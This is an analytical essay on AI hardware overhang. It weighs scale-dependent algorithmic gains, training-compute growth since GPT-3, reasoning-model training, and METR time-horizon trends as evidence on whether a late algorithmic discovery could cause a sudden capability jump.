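Stockfish 8 would have run on a computer from the 1990s, but nobody at the time could have written it. Its developers test every proposed change by having the program play thousands of games. A good home processor in 2021 could examine about 11,500 times as many positions a second as the 75 MHz Pentium of 1995. A set of test games that takes an hour on the newer machine would have taken about 16 months on the older one, so a programmer in 1995 would have had to guess whether most small changes helped.

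Earlier programmers also had less of each other's work to build on. Robert Houdart, who wrote the chess program Houdini, said programmers once had to invent every part of a chess program themselves, but by 2013 they could find techniques and working examples online in seconds. He credited two open-source programs, Stockfish and IPPOLIT, with much of Houdini's strength.

The $73 version of GPT-2 depends even more on later computing. Its training data, FineWeb-Edu, consists of web pages selected with the help of Meta's Llama 3, which took several thousand times as much computation to train as GPT-2. In 2019 nobody had a model that could do this sorting well. A copy of the finished dataset could have saved OpenAI a great deal of money, but producing it first would have cost far more than it saved.

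These delays are therefore a poor measure of how long the algorithm was the only thing missing, because developing the algorithms depended partly on better hardware. The ten-year gap in chess would be a fair model for general AI only if the missing algorithm were a theoretical insight of the kind McCarthy expected, rather than the product of millions of trials, as Stockfish's tuning was.

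## When algorithms need large compute to work or to be found

A lack of compute can hold back a new kind of AI if the system needs a lot of compute to run or train, or if researchers need a lot to find the idea and test it. Stockfish 8 runs on almost any computer and needs no training, but its developers needed an enormous number of test games to arrive at it. The search can also use more compute than the training for language models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

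An overhang can build up over many years only if the experiments needed to find the algorithm, the training and the running of the system all become affordable long before anyone has the idea. If running the system is too expensive, its owners can afford few copies. If training is too expensive, the discoverer has to wait for a bigger cluster. That cluster can run many copies, but their number depends on how much more training costs than running a copy, and a longer delay doesn't increase it. If the experiments are too expensive, researchers will probably find the idea soon after they can pay for them, which leaves little time for spare hardware to accumulate. In all three cases the paradigm, or basic way of building AI, is compute-gated, meaning that its progress depends on more compute rather than on new ideas.

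Training language models to reason is a recent example. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct ones. If the model never gets an answer right, there is nothing to reinforce. Epoch AI thinks this method would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it in 2019.

### A gain that depends on scale

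Researchers often express the value of a new algorithm as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one. If the old algorithm needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain accuracy and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 5. Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 for image recognition is a gain of this kind.

A single number can describe an algorithm's efficiency gain only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old algorithm uses compute C to train a model, the new one needs C/f(C) to train a model that performs equally well. If f(C) grows with C, the new algorithm is scale-dependent. For example, it might save half the compute in a small experiment and 99.9% in a very large one.

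Their main example is the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. It can use all the earlier tokens in a passage at once. Before then, the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones.

Gundlach and colleagues first tested smaller inventions on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same accuracy. It needed 1.87 times as much when they moved the step that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range back to its older position. It needed 1.67 times as much with an older procedure for adjusting the parameters, 1.44 times with an older way of representing word order, and 1.17 times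 with an older type of artificial neuron.

Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted total gain of a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing one change at a time to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much the newer engine contributed.

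They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see how each improved with compute. They measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Text is never fully predictable, so loss has a floor, which they put at 1.9. Above the floor, the results closely fit a power law:

loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

| Network | a | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
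| Transformer with 2017-style components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer with modern components | 86.2 | 0.093 |

A larger α means that errors shrink faster as compute grows. The two transformers have nearly the same α, so the newer components help by roughly the same factor at every size. The LSTM has a clearly lower α and falls further behind as compute increases. Setting the losses of an old and a new network equal gives the gain:

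f(C) = (a_old / a_new)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

When the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. For the switch from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer, the gain grows roughly as C^0.25, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.8. In the small experiments, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM already rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the transformer gave a gain of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017.

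The other scale-dependent change they found is in how developers split a training budget between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in proportion, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute developers save by switching to the Chinchilla rule. The saving is very small at 10²⁰ FLOP, but reaches a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 at 10²³ FLOP.

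They take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, and extrapolate to estimate a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM at that budget. The transformer with Kaplan's recipe contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and all the other inventions together 2.6. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the progress when the factors are converted to logarithms so that they can be added.

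The true share may be higher. Most of the remaining 2.6 comes from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, and Gundlach and colleagues assume its gain is always 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain also grows with compute. One estimates it at 7 for a budget of 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20 for 10²⁰ FLOP.

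### If the transformer had come six years later

The growing gain suggests that a late discovery could cause a bigger jump. Estimating how much larger the gain would have been if the transformer had been found in 2023 instead of 2017 requires comparing the same two networks in both years, each with the best balance of size and data. Dividing 352 by 77 gives 4.6, but that ratio also reflects Kaplan's recipe. The 352 is for a transformer with this recipe, which matters in 2023 but hardly matters at the scale of 2017.

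The table uses the fitted curves for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer. It assumes compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues use, and reach 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023.

| Year of discovery | Training budget | Saving when the transformer matches the best LSTM | Extra compute an LSTM would need to match a full-budget transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 29 times | 87 times |
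| 2020 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 82 times | 350 times |
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 230 times | 1,400 times |

A six-year delay would have made the gain 8 times as large by one measure and 16 times by the other. The measures differ because the LSTM improves so slowly that it needs much more compute to catch up. The values in the right-hand column are close to the published estimates of 77 for 2017 and about 1,300 for 2023 (with the Chinchilla correction).

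In the world with the delay, the best LSTM of 2023 would only match a transformer trained with 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight H100s at half their rated speed could train that transformer in about two hours. Developers who switched to the transformer and spent their usual budget would get the same gain as from a 230-fold increase in a transformer's compute. By Davidson and colleagues' rule of thumb, this gain is about four-fifths of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The same discovery in 2017 brought a gain of about half that step.

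The better algorithm has a smaller effect on the number of copies that can run. The networks in these experiments all trained on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so model size grows with the square root of training compute. A transformer that matched the best LSTM with 230 times less training compute would be about 15 times smaller, and the same chips could run roughly 15 times as many copies. In 2017 the factor would have been about 5. Over those six years, hardware growth would have added far more copies than the better algorithm did.

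These figures extrapolate from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP to a 2023 budget more than 10,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still agreeing at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain of 3,360 would become 485 or 35,860. The calculation also assumes that nobody would have improved the LSTM while the transformer was missing, and that companies would have kept raising their budgets for a much less useful technology. Both assumptions make the late jump look bigger than it probably would have been.

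### Why a late transformer is hard to imagine

The gain from a better algorithm can grow with compute. That growth would make a late discovery more powerful, but it also makes a long delay less likely, because even a poor implementation would clearly work. Forethought points out that someone who built a terrible transformer today might still get a hundredfold gain over the LSTM, instead of a thousandfold one.

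Suppose a first, careless version of the transformer is only a tenth as efficient as the proper version. By the fitted curves, it would need about 40% more compute than an LSTM in a 10¹⁶ FLOP experiment, and most researchers would drop it. It would be 4 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 12 times as efficient at 10²¹. An H100 at its rated peak does 10¹⁶ operations in five seconds and 10²¹ in about six days. As compute becomes cheaper, researchers therefore need less skill and patience to recognise a good idea of this kind.

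This puts a rough limit on the overhang if researchers can find a poor version of the algorithm by chance. The limit doesn't apply if the algorithm depends on a theoretical insight of the kind McCarthy expected, because even a crude version would have to wait for the theory.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because compute was growing so quickly. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a small amount of compute, or for methods that needed far more compute than anyone had and so could not be tested. If compute stopped growing, they might find more algorithms that work well in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The history of language models is therefore weak evidence that general AI requires a lot of compute.

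Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme model of scale dependence, in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 1,000 and A is 10, capability is 10,000. A discovery that raised A to 1,000 would multiply capability by 100. Raising A further would have no effect until T grew as well. In this model, a delay in finding better algorithms can lead to a sudden jump in capability once they are found, but the existing compute limits the size of that jump. If the algorithms are ahead of the compute, capability rises gradually as hardware improves, with no sudden jump from software.

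### Cheap to find, expensive to exploit

The evidence on how much compute researchers need to find new algorithms seems contradictory at first. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 inventions used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, or roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 11 days at its rated peak. About half also needed no more than eight H100s.

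The transformer was among the inventions that took little compute to develop. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs that together had about a hundredth of the speed of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 inventions used almost no compute, because they did exactly the same arithmetic faster and their inventors did not have to train a model to prove that they worked. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

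By contrast, Josephson (2025) concluded in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, that the most valuable inventions need large amounts of compute to develop and confirm. Josephson's team added three widely used improvements to a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters, and got a combined gain of 3.5. From the literature, they estimated that the transformer's gain on large models was 10 to 50. They also estimated that inventions that help only at scale account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

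Both findings can be true. Barnett counts each invention equally, so the transformer has the same weight as a slightly better rule for adjusting parameters. Josephson weighs inventions by how much compute they save, so the transformer dominates the total. The transformer did well enough in small experiments for other researchers to adopt it, but most of its benefit came only when they used far more compute to train much larger models.

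Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory a transformer needs when it runs. Its benefit was not obvious at first because its inventor tried it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 because finding the error it fixed required many very large training runs, and because the error made little difference until models became huge.

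Researchers also use large tests to rule out ideas that did well in small ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many inventions "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Barnett's totals leave out most of this testing, as well as the failed experiments that researchers never published, so they understate how much compute researchers used. However, the totals are not a minimum for the compute needed, because researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments and stopped the bad ones sooner.

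Small experiments have also grown. Excluding inventions that used almost no compute, the compute behind a new invention grew about 2.5-fold a year in Barnett's data. Josephson notes that a small experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That could be enough to reveal a scale-dependent gain without a full training run, which is one reason algorithms have kept improving even though few organisations can afford experiments at the frontier.

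Researchers could have tested the transformer years earlier on modest hardware, so an idea like it could in principle arrive long after the hardware it needs. Reasoning training had to wait for large models, so it could not have been overdue by much. The largest hardware overhang would come from an idea that takes as little compute to test as the transformer but that researchers fail to think of for some other reason.

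### How fast do algorithms improve?

If most gains depend on scale, it is hard to say how fast algorithms improve. The best-known estimate is from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024), which compared 231 models by release date, compute and accuracy. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a similar calculation for newer models, using scores that combine many benchmarks.

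Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the designs on the different collections with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 1.3 times | Changes to the core algorithm since 2018, without the transformer |
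| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.3 times | All algorithms since 2012, at 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Algorithms and data, at 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 1.6 times | The NanoGPT speedrun, with fixed data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | All algorithms since 2012, on budgets that grow every year |
| Epoch AI | 2.8 times | Models from 2012 to 2023 |
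| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | Newer models, mostly initial training |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | A best guess that includes later stages of training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Cheaper models catching up with earlier ones, 2023 to 2025 |

The lower half of the table mostly shows what leading developers gained while they were also spending more, whereas the upper half mostly shows how much better algorithms help on a small, fixed budget. Ho and colleagues assume that an algorithm's gain is the same at every scale. If everyone had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only made their models larger, its lead over the LSTM would have kept growing. A study that used the LSTM as its baseline could then report steady algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented a new algorithm since 2018.

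Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the baseline. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical except that they grow every year. The models' efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with the LSTM, but their gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of improvement is zero.

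Byrnes accepts this explanation and concludes that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core algorithm have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. The figure is low partly because he puts better data, longer inputs, reasoning training and tuning for particular chips in separate categories. He also suspects that some higher figures count the same gain twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, its training programs may fall from 60% to 40% of the chips' rated speed until engineers bring them back to 60%. The company may call this a 1.5-fold improvement in its algorithms, but anyone who counted the new chips as running at 60% has already included that gain.

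There are good objections to the low estimates too. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that Ho and colleagues had data on models of different sizes from different years. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, their method should in principle find no progress. In practice, compute and year were so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho largely accepts the criticism, but doubts that Gundlach and colleagues can extrapolate their own results so far. Ho also notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain.

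Better data could explain part of that improvement. Patel and Han found a gain of 12 from newer data over six years, compared with 3.7 from newer model designs. Their tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and they warn that carefully selecting data may help small models more than large ones. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two families of models from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. The reader thought DeepMind had better algorithms, but Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as many books.

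MIRI's very high numbers also include reductions in compute from distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The larger model has to be trained first, so the inventors of an entirely new kind of AI would have nothing to distil until their first system worked. They could then quickly make versions that need less compute.

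*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model by a factor of about 3 a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and of competition between sellers. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of this reduction. At that rate, the number of copies that a fixed stock of chips can run would triple every year, whereas the slowest of Epoch AI's price trends implied sevenfold growth.

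The rate of progress in training also affects r, which measures whether progress would speed up or slow down once AIs improve their own software. On a steady trend, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI notes that earlier estimates of r assumed that efficiency triples every year. If efficiency on fixed hardware actually grows 1.6-fold a year, an r of 1.2 based on that assumption falls to about 0.5, and progress slows down. If it grows tenfold, r rises to about 2.5, and progress accelerates strongly. Epoch AI leans towards thinking that a shortage of training compute would hold such AIs back, but gives roughly a 15% chance that software could still improve 100,000-fold in a year.

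Forethought gives another reason why past rates may be a poor guide when compute is already abundant. Each increase in compute lets researchers test algorithms that would have looked useless before, and human researchers normally have several years to explore them before the next increase. If general AI arrived after a long delay, when there was far more compute than researchers had learned to use, many of those algorithms might still be undiscovered, leaving them for the first copies of the AI to find.

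## Whether gradual scaling has used up the overhang

The basic case for thinking that gradual scaling has used up the overhang is that nearly all of the world's AI chips are already in use, much of it for training and running language models. A developer that finishes a better model has to take chips away from an older one or wait for a new data centre. Hardware and software have advanced together, so there was no long period in which cheap chips piled up with no known use.

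Chips already in use still count towards an overhang, but the effect of switching them to the new program depends heavily on what they were doing before. Suppose a data centre runs a million copies of a model that can do most of a programmer's job, and its owner replaces them with a million copies of one that can do all of it. The world gains some ability but no extra workers. If the same chips had been choosing advertisements, the switch would add a million programmers at once.

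### Why worse versions should come first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave a general reason to expect the milder kind of switch. Many people will be trying to build powerful AI, and it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something, which may be slower, more expensive or less reliable. Someone will therefore build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the better one. The worse AGI would already transform the world, bringing almost the same economic growth and military power as the better one.

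The argument is mainly about economic growth, but it also applies to spare chips. If better algorithms have been cutting the hardware needed for AGI to a third each year, the AGI that now runs on one card at two dollars an hour would have needed 81 cards four years earlier, at $162 an hour. Many lawyers charge more than that, so law firms would already have started buying it, and lower-paid professions would have followed as the price fell. By the time a copy fit on one card, these customers would have filled the data centres and pushed up the rent.

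The human brain is a counterexample. It is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans build rockets. If a modest change to a brain can make that much difference, a modest change to an AI might too. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so they are a poor example of a slightly worse engineer, whereas AI developers do try to make each version as useful as they can. This reply works well for language models, which thousands of people work on, but less well for an approach with few researchers and no customers, because nobody may be turning its weak versions into products.

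Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy still grows by a few per cent, so the prediction about growth is untested. But the narrower claim that weaker systems absorb the spare resources first can be checked against what developers have done since 2020.

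### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

For several years after GPT-3, companies plainly spent less on training than they could have. Andy Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and a similar amount on buildings and equipment, so he thought it entirely plausible that someone would spend $1 billion or more on a model a hundred times larger. *Are we in an AI overhang?* predicted projects of that size at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

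The largest training runs in fact grew like this:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | mid-2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 times |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 65 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 130 times |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | over 10²⁶ | over 300 times |
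| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 times |

OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, so that row gives an outside estimate. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives the lower bound for Grok 3.

The hundredfold increase took roughly four years. Over the whole period, the largest runs grew about 4.2-fold a year, close to the 4.5-fold trend that Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) quotes from Epoch AI. So companies closed a large gap at the ordinary pace of the industry.

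Jones conceded much of this nine months after publishing the essay, when he called it "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within another 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely. PaLM came close to the tenfold increase. He still believed that AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who controlled the money had been much harder than he expected.

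In comments under the essay, Gwern Branwen suggests why. Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories at the time, wanted research that could soon go into products. DeepMind's leaders thought they would have to reproduce the brain module by module to reach AGI, and that each module still had to be invented. Neither laboratory shared the belief of OpenAI's leaders that making the same network bigger would be enough. By 2022 both had moved a long way towards OpenAI's view.

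The published scaling formula was expected to break down when larger models ran short of data, and another reader pointed out that GPT-3 had already used more than a third of the compute needed to reach that point. The gap in spending therefore didn't mean that a billion-dollar run would have worked in 2020. Developers still had to find the Chinchilla rule and learn to keep far more chips working together.

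A training run costing $1 billion, or close to it, did happen five years after Jones's essay. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the cost of the chips for DeepSeek-V3, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at around $6 million. At the same cost per FLOP, Grok 4 would have cost about $1 billion.

By one measure, most of the gap between the largest training run so far and the largest a company could carry out has closed since 2020. Jones thought an increase of 100 to 1,000 times was possible then. If OpenAI had put all of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents into a single run at the end of 2025, and they had worked at 30% of their rated speed for 100 days, the run would have used about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 18 times as much as Grok 4. An 18-fold increase is about two years' growth at the usual rate, and OpenAI would have had to shut down ChatGPT and all its experiments to achieve it.

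A factor of 18 is still large enough to matter. Redwood Research observed in May 2025 that no company except xAI seemed to be keeping a model in service that was trained with much more compute than GPT-4. Reports at the time attributed this to disappointing returns from larger pretraining runs, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers were spending as much as they could, but on experiments, serving users and other kinds of training. A discovery that made huge pretraining runs worthwhile again could therefore fairly quickly raise the compute used in them by an order of magnitude.

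### A training method that began with little compute

The next gap opened in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, without using much more training compute. The improvement came from an added stage of reasoning training.

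At first this stage used much less compute than pretraining. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model with benchmark scores similar to o1's, generated about 2 trillion tokens in its reasoning training and used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of what its pretraining had used. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* compares the cost of this training, about $1 million, with the tens of millions that leading laboratories often spent on pretraining. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. The figures for these two models are less informative, because both learned partly from examples written by other companies' reasoning models.

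By then the largest pretraining runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers had more than a hundred times as much compute as the promising new method was using. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this as a "crossover point". He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on the new stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. In the late-discovery argument's terms, this was a small overhang of training compute, and it was widely known in the industry.

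OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, came four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute for reasoning training. If every developer had continued at that pace, reasoning training would have caught up with the largest training runs in 8 to 15 months. This estimate starts from R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP, with reasoning training growing tenfold every three to five months and the largest runs growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI similarly expected the two to converge by 2026. After that, reasoning training could grow only as fast as total training compute.

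Redwood Research thought the ceiling was closer. It guessed that o3's reasoning training had already used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, which left room to scale up by another factor of 30, not enough for two more steps like the one from o1 to o3. The available evidence is consistent with a short gap. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, less than a year after OpenAI's first preview of o1, it announced that it had run the reasoning training at the scale of pretraining.

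Besides compute, the method needed practice problems that were hard, varied and possible to mark, and nobody had an unlimited supply. Redwood Research understood in 2025 that the shortage of such problems, rather than of chips, was holding reasoning training back. Developers also had to run many side experiments to see which problems and rewards worked. This is one reason a hundredfold surplus of compute did not lead to a hundredfold larger training run within a week.

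### What happened to capabilities

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model it had tested was about an hour.

If surplus compute had caused a jump, it should have shown up when developers enormously scaled up reasoning training. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. By those arguments, the scale-up might have brought the horizon to eight hours by August, but it did not. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 before that. Greenblatt saw faster progress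 but no very large jumps.

By January 2026 the acceleration was clearer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole record. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that they doubled every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025, or grew about tenfold a year, up from about threefold. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index also roughly doubled in speed in early 2024, so the acceleration was not limited to METR's tasks. Two years at the faster rate would make horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, equivalent to about two extra years of progress at the old rate.

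The same essay predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training took up a sizeable share of compute and developers could no longer multiply it by ten. The prediction was sensible, but so far it looks wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. The uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few sufficiently hard tasks left. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

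Part of the explanation may be that AI now does some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up its work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times), and most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing research. Outsiders cannot check this very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

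If the assessment is right, it supports Christiano's picture, because models that fall short of AGI are already speeding up AI research, using chips that would otherwise have been spare when the first AGI arrived. It also means that a takeoff can be fast without a hardware jump. A tenfold improvement every year gives governments and companies little time to react, even if there is no sudden jump in any one month.

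The measurements have real problems, but these affect the estimated length of the time horizons more than how fast they double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, accounted for the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer.

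A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. In OpenAI's data, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours in everyday research, far below the 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

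The sources agree that there was no sudden jump, which matters more for the overhang than the exact level. Developers twice had access to far more training compute than they were using, and they took about four years to close the gap after GPT-3 and about one year after o1. Progress was fast both times. But the conditions favoured a gradual outcome, because the developers already had a working system, they could see roughly what a larger version would do, and the surplus was training compute, which takes months to use. A finished program that only needed to be copied onto existing machines would face fewer delays.

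### If compute growth slows

Developers cannot keep increasing their compute fourfold a year for long. Redwood Research estimated in 2025 that AI chips used about 15% of the world's advanced chip-making capacity, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before chipmakers have to build more factories. It expected compute growth to slow around 2029, and progress in AI to slow perhaps two or three years later.

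Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used to train a model, E the compute used for experiments, and A the quality of the algorithms, measured by how many times they multiply the value of training compute. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)  and  dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

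In the first, the horizon depends only on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In the second, which describes research, more compute for experiments brings faster progress, and a larger β means new ideas get harder to find as the algorithms improve.

If E grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Since both horizons and compute grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, F must be a power law, so that Y rises in proportion to (A × C)^γ for some constant γ. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of the budget, then

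growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Everything in front of the growth of compute is constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family used nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of compute, so a plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, or 95% after correcting for models that had trained on too much or too little data for their size. This is fairly weak support, because the lines levelled off slightly at the top and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

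They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, which imply slower growth from about 2028. AI that can complete a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Longer and more reliable horizons are delayed more because a larger share of the progress they require comes after the slowdown.

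The model's conclusions depend mostly on the assumption that only compute limits research. Its second equation leaves out human and AI researchers, so the model rules out a software-driven takeoff from the start, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. The assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI labour already matters.

Recent progress is also hard to fit to the formula. Horizons used to grow about 3.3-fold a year while compute grew three- to fourfold. If the relation were strictly proportional, tenfold yearly growth in horizons would have required compute to grow about 11-fold, but OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year* concludes that progress depends less on compute than people had thought, because companies can find new methods that need only a fraction of their training budget. A defender of the model could answer that such methods give a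 temporary boost and that the long-run relation will return, but then growth in horizons would have to slow before long.

If capabilities follow compute, language models cannot fall far behind the hardware. But a slowdown would then delay AGI by years, and in that time someone could find a different kind of AI that makes better use of the tens of millions of chips already installed. If progress depends more on new methods, someone could still find a valuable one late, when there is a lot of compute to run it on.

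### The case that an overhang remains

Neural networks still take far less computation to run than to train, so if the first AGI is a language model, its developer will probably be able to run hundreds of thousands of copies on the training cluster. Within days, the developer could also load the new model onto the machines that serve the old one.

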